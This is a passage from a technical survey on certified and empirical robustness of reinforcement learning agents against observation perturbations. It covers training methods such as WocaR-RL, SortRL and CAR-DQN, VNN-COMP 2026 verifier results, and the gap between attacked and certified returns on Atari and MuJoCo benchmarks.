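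Their method, WocaR-RL, adds a second Q-network that estimates the worst-case return, Q̲. Its training target is

r + γ · min over a′ in Â(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′),

where Â(s′) contains every action that a convex relaxation cannot rule out when the adversary perturbs the next observation. If the set contained only the actions an adversary can really cause, repeated updates with exact expectations would converge to the true worst-case value. With the larger set they converge to a lower bound.

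Loose bounds make the target more pessimistic. Suppose the next state is (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and Q̲ is 3 for action A and 2.5 for action B. Separate output intervals leave both actions possible, so the target uses the lower value, 2.5, and equals 1 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 3.475. Linear bounds on the margin rule out B, which raises the target to 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97.

The policy then minimises

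L_RL + κ₁ · L_wst + κ₂ · L_reg.

L_RL is the ordinary loss. L_wst is the negative of the average Q̲ of the policy's actions, so minimising it favours actions that remain good under later attacks. L_reg penalises changes in the policy's output, as in SA-PPO, but multiplies the penalty in each state by the difference between that state's highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, for example, this difference is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

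WocaR-RL can estimate Q̲ from data the agent has already collected. An earlier method, ATLA, needs extra experience because it alternates between training the agent and training an adversary by reinforcement learning. WocaR-RL also needs no model of the environment, unlike CAROL. However, its Q̲ is a trained network's estimate, so it is not a certified bound. With continuous actions, the minimum in the target is also approximate, because Liang and colleagues search for it with 50 steps of gradient descent.

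### Training on sets of inputs and gradients

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend DDPG so that a whole set passes through the network at each training step. The observation becomes a zonotope of radius ε, and the policy network turns it into a zonotope of possible actions. The agent takes the action at the centre. The training loss then has two parts, one for the position of the set and one for its size. For the Q-network, the loss is

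½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln(diameter),

where c is the centre of the set of outputs, y is the usual target and η is a weight. The policy network's update likewise moves the centre towards actions with higher Q-values and shrinks the set of actions.

Each point in the set of possible actions has its own gradient, whereas an attack would supply a gradient at only one point. Suppose the possible actions are 0.3 + 0.10p − 0.05q, where p and q lie between −1 and 1, so they range from 0.15 to 0.45. The gradient of the log diameter has the same size for both coefficients, so a step might shrink their sizes to 0.09 and 0.04. The highest action then falls to 0.43, the lowest rises to 0.17 and the centre stays at 0.3.

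The method can compute sets for both networks or only for the policy network. Computing them only for the policy network requires less memory, but the resulting agents are more cautious. A simulated drone trained this way rose more slowly to its target height. In tasks with known dynamics, Wendl and colleagues could verify their agents for perturbations up to nine times as large as for ordinary agents. The method in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* also trains on sets.

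### Building the limit into the network

An alternative to penalising sensitivity is to use an architecture that limits it by design. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents SortRL, which uses the SortNet architecture. SortNet also did well in image classification at large perturbation radii. Each unit adds a constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, with ρ between 0 and 1, so their total never exceeds 1.

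If each input moves by at most ε, so does each absolute value, each entry of the sorted list, and therefore the weighted sum. The same holds for every layer, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz in the largest coordinate change. A perturbation can lower the chosen action's score by at most ε and raise another action's by at most ε, so the chosen action stays the same at any radius below half the margin. Checking this takes only one ordinary forward pass.

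SortNet subtracts the average output of each layer, and this average keeps changing as an agent explores. Nie and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary teacher agent and record the actions it takes, using 100,000 states for video games. The SortNet student learns from this fixed dataset by minimising a loss that adds λ times the cross-entropy with the teacher's action to a term that encourages a larger margin, up to a set threshold. The margin term applies only when the student already agrees with the teacher, so it does not reinforce mistakes. λ falls during training, which gives the margin term more relative weight.

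This turns the problem back into classification, with fixed labels and data. The student can copy the teacher's mistakes, and it trains only on states that the teacher visited. SortRL also applies only to discrete actions. Its outputs are scores for comparing actions rather than estimates of return, because the true return can change much faster than the architecture allows.

### Training costs

Oikarinen and colleagues measured 17 hours of training for RADIAL-DQN and 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware. Both figures include the initial ordinary training, and RADIAL's robust training alone was about six times as fast as SA-DQN's. The relaxation probably explains part of the difference, since RADIAL uses plain IBP and SA-DQN's relaxed version uses the slower CROWN-IBP. Liang and colleagues report the same two figures and 18 hours for WocaR-DQN, with 6 million frames for each method. Fischer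 and colleagues' runs of 4 million frames took 4 to 30 hours, depending on the settings.

For simulated robots, the number of training steps matters as well as the time per step. WocaR-PPO used half as many training steps as RADIAL-PPO and ATLA on three of the four robots tested, and three quarters as many on Ant. Set-based training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary DDPG when only the policy network used sets, and 4.2 to 5.3 times as long when both networks did. The policy networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

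### Whether there is a best robust policy to find

All these methods look for a policy that does well against the strongest adversary. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an adversary can alter the observations. In their three-state environment, no deterministic policy does as well in every state as one that chooses actions by coin flip, and no policy, deterministic or random, is best in all three states.

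Training still has a goal, because in a finite environment with a fixed starting state, some policy has the highest worst-case return from that state. But that policy may not be the best from a different starting state, and it may perform worse than an ordinary agent when there is no attack.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that such conflicts are rare. They assume that the adversary can show the agent only states with the same optimal action as the true state. Formally, with Q* as the optimal Q-function without an adversary, every allowed observation ŝ must satisfy

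argmax Q*(ŝ, a) = argmax Q*(s, a),

where each argmax is over the actions a. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy. It takes the same action whatever the adversary shows, so it loses nothing, and no policy can do better under attack than the best policy does without one.

Zhang's environment violates the assumption because the adversary may show the agent any state, and the optimal action is not the same in all three states. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about how often real tasks resemble this environment.

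Li and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail only within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where Q* jumps. They estimate that the volume of these exceptions is roughly proportional to εᵈ, where d is the number of state variables, which would be negligible for most tasks. But this estimate holds only if the ties and jumps occur at isolated points. Ties usually occur along the whole boundary between regions with different best actions, and the volume near a boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε.

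The two-action network shows the difference if we treat its outputs as Q*. For s₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and s₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, both ReLUs are active and the actions tie along the line s₁ = 0.75. With ε = 0.01, the states within ε of this line make up 2% of the square, whereas ε² is 0.01%.

High dimensionality can make this worse. Suppose the best action depends on whether the average brightness of DQN's 28,224 pixels is above ½. If every pixel is random, about 98% of images are within one grey level of the boundary. Real game frames are far from random, so this example is little evidence about Atari, but it shows that high dimensionality alone does not make exceptions rare.

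An agent may also spend much of its time near a boundary between actions. In pole balancing, for example, the best push switches between left and right near the upright position, where a good agent keeps the pole.

Exceptions near a tie need not reduce the return much, because the competing actions are almost equally good there. Suppose that moving the state by ε changes each Q*-value by at most Lε, for some constant L. An agent that takes the optimal action for the observed state then loses at most 2Lε of value per step, and at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) over the episode, which is 200Lε when γ = 0.99. In a smooth environment, the ordinary optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal against small perturbations, even where Li's assumption fails. The bound does not hold where Q* jumps, for example at the edge of a cliff, and a robust agent may have to stay farther from such places.

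Ordinary agents can fail under tiny attacks even if the ordinary optimum is robust. Li and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training minimises an average error, which can be small even when the network is badly wrong in many thin slices of the state space. For example, the states might lie on a line of length 1, with the agent choosing wrongly in 100 evenly spaced slices, each 0.0001 wide. The agent is then wrong in only 1% of states, but an adversary with ε = 0.01 can reach a wrong choice from every state. A small maximum error prevents wrong choices except in states where the best actions have nearly equal values.

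Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore concentrates on the largest errors in each batch. For transition i with training target yᵢ, it computes the worst error over the perturbation set,

eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of |yᵢ − Q(ŝ, aᵢ)|,

and minimises a weighted sum of these errors. The weights are proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ), so a smaller λ puts more emphasis on the worst transitions. PGD can estimate eᵢ and IBP can bound it. If the target for action A in the example is 3, the ordinary error is zero, but the interval [1.8, 4.2] gives a worst error of 1.2. In a batch with one other transition whose worst error is 0.2, and with λ = 1, A's transition gets 73% of the weight. CAR-PPO applies the same weighting to a worst-case version of PPO's loss.

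Li and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. Without attacks, CAR-DQN with interval bounds scored about 49,400 in RoadRunner and 33.2 in Freeway, while ordinary DQN scored 41,500 and 33.9. But CAR-DQN started from an already trained DQN agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps, so longer training may explain some of the gain in RoadRunner. The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, whereas training with interval bounds restricts which policies a network of a given size can represent.

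## How verification scales to policy networks

A verifier has to compute bounds on a network's outputs that are tight enough to show whether the specification holds. A computer that can run a feedforward network can usually compute interval bounds for it too, since they take about as much work as two forward passes. But these bounds may be too loose to prove anything. When Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated ordinary DQN agents on four Atari games at ε = 1/255, the action certification rate was zero in every game. For DQN agents trained with their RADIAL method, it was between 89% and 99.8%. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in robustness, since attacks easily change the ordinary agents' actions, but network size explains little of it.

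The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. The observation size, the layer types and the number of time steps usually matter more.

### Observation size and input splitting

The same ε is a much larger disturbance for a policy with many inputs. Suppose a unit reads n inputs with weights of size 1/√n, which keeps its typical output the same for any n. If every input can change by ε, the unit's weighted sum can change by √n · ε. At ε = 1/255, this is 0.009 for a policy with 5 inputs and 0.66 for one that reads all 28,224 pixels of a DQN observation. A convolutional unit reads only a small patch of the image, which reduces the effect in the first layer, but later layers combine many patches. A pixel policy therefore tends to have many more unstable ReLUs.

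When the observation has few dimensions, the verifier can also split the input space. In the two-action example at (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, interval bounds with elision give a lower bound of −0.3 on action A's margin, although the true minimum is 0.1. Suppose the verifier cuts the range of s₂ into five strips of width 0.08 and leaves s₁ whole. In the top strip, s₂ lies between 0.12 and 0.2, so h₁ is at least 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92 and h₂ is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The margin is then at least 0.92 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.02. The other four strips give the same bound, so IBP certifies action A with five runs, one per strip.

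If every input had to be split into five pieces, a policy with 5 inputs would need 3,125 boxes, which a GPU can process quickly. A policy with 100 inputs would need about 10⁷⁰. Halving each coordinate of a DQN observation just once gives about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶ boxes. A good verifier splits only the inputs that matter most, as in the example, but thousands of pixels in an image may each matter a little.

Verifiers for large networks therefore split on ReLUs, because each split restricts a combination of many pixels. PyRAT, an abstract interpretation tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs for small problems and the ReLUs for larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at the same time. Splitting on ReLUs also becomes intractable if many of them are unstable and each affects the margin only slightly.

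### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, is the best measure of what current tools can do. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools competed in 2026 on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, which ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost.

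A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Each benchmark's scores are then rescaled so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, which at least half of the participating teams had voted to include.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with a branch and bound solver that runs on a GPU. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled just under 80%.

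An entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much the results depend on splitting, because it works without it. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the instance. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Basic methods can therefore find most of the known violations, but most of the proofs need something stronger. Each team chose its own tool's settings, so the leading results also benefit from expert tuning.

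### Results on control networks

Four benchmarks come directly from control. The solved shares are for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Proved / refuted | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 / 47 | 3 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 6 / 6 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 68 / 12 | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 59 / 1 | 9 |

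Verification tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu. In 2017, checking the original properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two.

The benchmark also shows that input splitting can compensate for loose bounds. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines plain IBP with input splitting, proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple, which has tighter bounds but no splitting, proved 54. On a set of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121 true properties and Agate proved none. Missing features may explain part of Agate's failure, but input splitting would also be expected to fail with that many inputs.

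The cersyve networks combine a policy, a model of the dynamics and a learned safety certificate. For every state in a bounded region, a verifier has to prove that if the certificate labels the state safe, it satisfies the safety constraint and the system never leaves the set of states labelled safe. The proof covers far more than the neighbourhoods of states visited in test episodes.

LSNC-ReLU has some of the smallest networks in the competition, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties. Its networks combine a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a Lyapunov function and a small network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. Each specification covers a ring of states where the Lyapunov function lies between two values. Even a network with 275 parameters can behave in complicated ways over such a large region.

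The LinearizeNN benchmark uses a policy that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. It puts an image generator in front of the policy. The generator produces the runway view from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so the verifier can split their ranges, even though the policy receives an image. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it would not cover rain if the generator never learned to draw it.

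When a policy has few inputs, verification can map the set of input values that lead to unsafe outputs, as well as check whether any exist. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for doing this. For VCAS, another aircraft collision avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which computes guaranteed approximations of the unsafe set, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds. On a harder flight task, Dubin's rejoin, PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 78.7% of the unsafe set.

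### What 138 million parameters means

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, with about 20 minutes allowed for each. The result depends on the kind of property, so it doesn't show that α,β-CROWN could verify any policy of that size.

The specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. VGG16's first layer has 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 9 positions for each filter, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The affected region grows in later layers, but most ReLUs remain stable and the network is nearly linear over the perturbation set. When all the inputs can change at once, this can be true only if the radius is very small. About nine tenths of the parameters are in the last three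 layers, where they add to the memory and computation but create few extra cases to split.

Other image benchmarks confirm that size and difficulty are only loosely related.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
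| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45, all refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that simple bounds could already verify, so these shares are not estimates for typical images. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which round their internal values to +1 or −1.

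The share of instances a verifier can solve also depends on the size of the perturbation set. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a classifier has to recognise indoor objects when a robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The set-based method for visuomotor policies allowed far larger shifts, but its guarantee was only probabilistic.

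### Agents that act on pixels

VNN-COMP has no benchmark for game-playing agents, so the evidence about them comes from work on robust training. Oikarinen and colleagues certified actions of their convolutional Atari agents at ε = 1/255. At 3/255 and 5/255, they report only rewards under PGD attacks. RADIAL-DQN kept its perfect Pong score of 21 under attack at 5/255, but its certificates cover only 1/255.

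They also trained agents on three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. These agents used IMPALA-CNN, a convolutional network much larger than the Atari ones. On Fruitbot, under attacks of size 5/255 on levels drawn from the full range, an ordinary PPO agent scored 8.5 and RADIAL-PPO scored 25.8. They computed interval bounds on this network throughout training, so the bounds were clearly feasible to compute. But the main text reports only the ProcGen agents' rewards with and without attacks, not certificates, so interval bounds have been used to train larger pixel policies than any they are known to have certified.

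### Memory and time steps

A recurrent policy carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its action depends on past observations as well as the current one. Verifying it over T steps requires analysing T linked copies of the network together with the environment.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies policies with one or two recurrent layers of at most 32 units each. The method first propagates bounds through time. If these bounds do not settle whether the property holds, it uses mixed-integer programming. The bounds then help identify stable ReLUs, which leaves the solver fewer cases to consider.

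One task was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land in unpredictable wind. The table shows how many seconds it took to determine whether the craft's tilt is below π/30 (6 degrees) after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Unrolling into a feedforward network | Mixed-integer programming alone | Bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
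| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

Bounds alone were enough for the first two steps and, for this tilt limit, the third. Later steps needed the slower solver. The combined method took about eight times as long for 10 steps as for 5. At that rate, 20 steps would take almost seven hours, and a landing usually takes hundreds of steps. In another task, with two or four agents whose recurrent layers had only eight units, verification time also grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

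Hosseini and colleagues avoided the time limit in cartpole by searching for an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the system can never leave. If the pole is balanced in every state in the set, it stays balanced forever. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, they proved within 12 seconds that a pole that starts upright at the centre always stays within the required angle. They quickly refuted the same property for a policy with a single layer of 16 units, and ran out of time on some properties of one with 32. The proof applies to a piecewise linear approximation of the physics, because the solver cannot handle the trigonometric functions in the original.

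### Transformer and diffusion policies

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply computed values by weights that are also computed, using a softmax function (a ratio of exponentials). Marzari and colleagues add that a transformer policy may attend to a history of varying length, so it is not obvious what the perturbation set should contain. They list such policies as an open challenge.

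The transformers in VNN-COMP are small image classifiers with two or three layers, which their designers simplified further to make verification possible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties at ε = 1/255. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, and no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark is a weak test of ACT's claim because its proposers had removed the images for which an attack succeeded, so a false proof is less likely to be caught. ACT also gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

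A diffusion policy, now common in robotics, starts from a random action sequence and runs a network on it repeatedly to remove the noise. Ten rounds make the network to be verified ten times as deep, and bounds loosen quickly with depth. Whoever writes the specification must also choose whether the guarantee should hold for one fixed draw of the noise or every draw.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write that current tools, many of which can handle only feedforward networks of modest depth, often cannot analyse transformers and diffusion models. They cite initial attempts to do so with reachability analysis, but regard scaling these to real robot policies as future work. For complex robot policies, the practical alternative is often a monitor that checks for errors while the robot runs. Such monitors already work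 on real robot arms, but they detect failures during execution instead of ruling them out beforehand.

### How far to trust a verdict

A verifier is a large program and can have errors. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main track. α,β-CROWN had one such case, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Agate's developer found a bug that had corrupted its counterexamples, so a high count does not necessarily mean that a tool's proofs are unsound.

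A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on the input. A false proof is harder to detect, because this normally requires another tool to find a counterexample. For example, SobolBox searches sampled inputs for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if those outputs are safe. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. SobolBox still got full marks on LinearizeNN because its answers happened to be correct, but the same approach led to two penalties on a benchmark of image generators.

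Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. SAT ReLU encodes random logic puzzles as networks, much like the 3SAT construction in the hardness proof, so the organisers know every answer in advance. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on it. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find, so it can expose tools that are too quick to report "holds" when attacks fail. Vibecheck settled 53 of its 60 instances without an error. α,β-CROWN settled 59 and got the last one wrong, while NeuralSAT settled 27 and got eight wrong.

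Rounding can make the right answer unclear. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, which could make a true property look false. In the two-action example with ε = 0.2499, action A is safe by a margin of 0.0002, but an observation 0.0002 outside the perturbation set makes the policy choose action B by the same margin. With a tolerance of that size, one tool could prove the property and another could refute it, and both would count as correct.

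In 2026, the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers computed the output themselves with a fixed version of standard software. If the output fell short of the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but the organisers did not use its answer to penalise tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference output also contains rounding errors.

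Rounding can also make a proof wrong. PyRAT accounts for this when it runs on a CPU, but the fastest methods depend on GPUs. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

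## The gap between verified and measured robustness

An agent's true worst-case return lies between a sound lower bound and the return measured under attack. For trained agents, these two values are often so far apart that the same agent looks nearly perfect under attack and useless according to the bound. Weak attacks, loose bounds and the difference between single actions and whole episodes all contribute to the gap.

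### Splitting the gap

We can split the gap exactly for the corridor robot that steers back towards the centre. It starts on the centre line, and its position sensor can be off by up to 0.2 metres. Suppose it loses one point per metre from the centre at each of five steps.

- Under an attack that makes the sensor read 0.2 metres too high and too low in turn, the return is −0.36.
- The strongest adversary keeps the error on the same side throughout, which gives −0.81.
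- Interval bounds guarantee only −2.96.

The attacked and certified returns differ by 2.60, of which 0.45 comes from the weak attack and 2.15 from the loose bounds.

For a single decision of a neural network, a complete verifier can compute the exact value, which lies between the attack result and the certified bound. On Gowal and colleagues' digit classifier at ε = 0.1, the error was 2.11% under PGD, 2.23% with an exact solver and 2.92% with interval bounds. Loose bounds therefore caused at least 0.69 of the 0.81 percentage points between the error under attack and the certified error.

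One can still measure parts of the gap without an exact value. If a stronger attack lowers an agent's score ten points further than a weaker one, the weaker attack underestimated the possible damage by at least ten points. If a tighter bound certifies more actions, the looser bound failed to certify some actions that were robust.

For agents, neither remedy closes the further gap between the margin at one step and the return over an episode. In He and colleagues' navigation tests, a policy could pass a safety check in nearly every state and still collide often. Even exact margins at every step would not measure how much reward an agent loses when its action changes. An exhaustive search over the possible actions does, but it is feasible only for short episodes, such as the 80 frames of Freeway on which Oikarinen and colleagues checked their greedy estimate, GWC. Zhang and colleagues consider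 it impossible to certify a reward for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

### Atari agents at a radius of one grey level

The table shows scores and certificates for Atari agents at ε = 1/255. Zhang and colleagues reported the figures for SA-DQN trained with PGD, and Oikarinen and colleagues reported the rest. The attack uses ten steps of PGD on every frame, with the aim of changing the agent's action. The last column is the action certification rate (ACR), and dashes mark missing figures.

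| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD | GWC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | – |
| Pong | SA-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 | 21.0 | – | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN (convex) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 75.5% |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
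| Freeway | SA-DQN (PGD) | 33.9 | 23.7 | – | 0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN (convex) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | – |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN (PGD) | 1,245 | 1,006 | – | 0% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN (convex) | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,345 | 98.1% |
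| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 852 | 71.8% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0 | – |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN (PGD) | 34,032 | 20,402 | – | 0% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN (convex) | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 | 92.3% |

For ordinary DQN all the measures agree. The attack succeeds, so the agent really is fragile, and better bounds could not change that verdict.

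SA-DQN trained with PGD wins every point of Pong under attack, but none of its actions are certified. Its training penalises only the changes of action that PGD finds, so nothing in the loss tightens the bounds. Its true worst-case score could lie anywhere from −21 to 21. When Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN with PGD, it still scored 43,286 points in RoadRunner under attack, also with no certified actions. A complete verifier could in principle determine whether individual actions are robust, but it might run out of time, as it usually did on the image classifiers that De Palma trained against attacks.

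Ordinary A3C also scores 21 in Pong under PGD, but its GWC is −21. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the attack has so little effect. The A3C network has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch and so absorb many small changes. A3C also trains with more randomness, which may teach it to recover from an occasional odd action.

The GWC of −21 is weak evidence that A3C is vulnerable at 1/255. If the bounds exclude no action, GWC is the score of an agent that takes its least preferred action at every step, and almost any agent would lose Pong that way. A3C does have a weakness at larger perturbations. Under PGD it still scores 21 at 3/255, but it scores −17.9 at 5/255. Its worst-case score at 1/255 is unknown.

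SA-DQN with convex relaxations has the widest gap in the table, scoring 44,300 under PGD and 0 on GWC in RoadRunner. At about 40% of its steps, the bounds fail to rule out at least one other action, and GWC always takes the lowest-valued action that remains possible. Some of these actions may be impossible to trigger, which would make the zero an artefact of loose bounds. Others may be possible but hard for PGD to find. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same score when they ran PGD for 50 steps instead of 10, but a longer run of the same search can get stuck at the same points.

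Running a complete verifier on the uncertified steps would narrow this gap by raising verified robustness and lowering measured robustness. For each step it settled, the verifier would either certify the action or find an observation that changes it, which an attacker could use. None of these Atari comparisons includes such a test.

RADIAL-DQN has the opposite pattern in Pong, where it loses no points under PGD or on GWC even though the bounds leave 10.6% of its actions uncertified. RADIAL's loss allows this uncertainty between actions of similar value, which are common in Pong. SA-DQN penalises every possible change of action and reaches an ACR of 100%, but it gains no points from the extra certificates.

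SA-DQN's results in Pong and Freeway are the only ones in the table that are guaranteed for the tested episodes, because every action is certified. Its guaranteed score in Freeway is 30.0. RADIAL-DQN scores higher there under attack, about 33, but without a complete guarantee.

GWC estimates the worst-case return but does not guarantee a lower bound on it. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN has a GWC of 45,770, which is higher than its score without any attack, even though a true worst-case return cannot exceed the return without an attack. The difference is within the sampling error of 20 runs.

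The ACR also varies between papers. For SA-DQN with convex relaxations in RoadRunner, Zhang and colleagues report 47.5%, Oikarinen and colleagues 60.2% and Li and colleagues 81.9%. Differences in the saved network, the bounding method and the states visited could each explain some of this variation, so a gap of a few percentage points between agents from separate papers means little.

### Stronger attacks on the same agents

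Researchers who later tested RADIAL-DQN found much lower scores at larger radii. The table compares three evaluations at ε = 5/255, five times the training radius. Li and colleagues used MinBest, another gradient attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. Wu and Vorobeychik ran four attacks and kept the lowest score.

| Game | No attack | Ten-step PGD | MinBest | Lowest of four attacks |
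|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 | −17.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,350 | 1,183 | 733 | 582 |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 | 23,820 | 25,434 | 7,195 |

In Pong, a PGD attack with ten steps did not lower the agent's perfect score, but one with thirty steps made the agent lose nearly every point. The original ten-step test therefore missed a possible drop of at least 38.7 points, out of the 42 between a perfect win and a total loss.

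One cause of such failures is obfuscated gradients, which give an attack no useful direction even though damaging perturbations exist. Wu and Vorobeychik saw this problem in agents they trained with RADIAL over a series of increasing radii. For one Pong agent, the gradient was nearly zero almost everywhere.

To address this, they relied less on the gradient. One of the four attacks draws 1,000 random starting points in the perturbation set and takes a single large gradient step from each. It then picks the resulting observation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value. This was often the strongest attack when gradients were obfuscated, but 30-step PGD was typically stronger otherwise.

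An attack can also have the wrong objective. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and −5. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the agent leaves the first action, even if it switches to the second and loses only 0.1. Such attacks may overstate the robustness of RADIAL agents in particular, since their training permits switches between actions of similar value. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore train with perturbations chosen to minimise the value of the action the agent will take, as estimated by a second Q-network.

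Reported scores alone sometimes show that an attack was weak. A larger perturbation set contains every smaller one, so the worst-case return cannot rise with ε. Yet one of Wu and Vorobeychik's comparison agents in Freeway scored 9.7 under attack at ε = 10/255, 11.6 at 15/255 and 18.0 at 20/255. Its worst-case return at 20/255 can be no higher than about 9.7, so the attacks at that radius overestimated it by at least eight points.

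Certificates are immune to these problems, but these agents have none beyond 1/255, so every claim of robustness at larger radii rests on attacks.

### Attack strength in continuous control

For simulated robots, the choice of attack matters even more. Zhang and colleagues tested each PPO agent with five attacks:

- Random noise needs no knowledge of the policy.
- The critic attack looks for harmful observations with the value network left over from training.
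- The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action distribution most.
- The robust Sarsa (RS) attack estimates how much reward each action leads to, and then looks for an observation that triggers a bad action.
- RS+MAD combines the last two objectives.

RS takes more work than the others. The attacker runs the finished policy and uses the resulting experience to train a new Q-network with Sarsa, a classic algorithm for estimating the value of a fixed policy's actions. The training loss also penalises the Q-network if a tiny change in the action changes its output a lot. Without this penalty, the Q-network would be fragile, and its gradient could point to actions that only appear harmful.

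The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, with ε = 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

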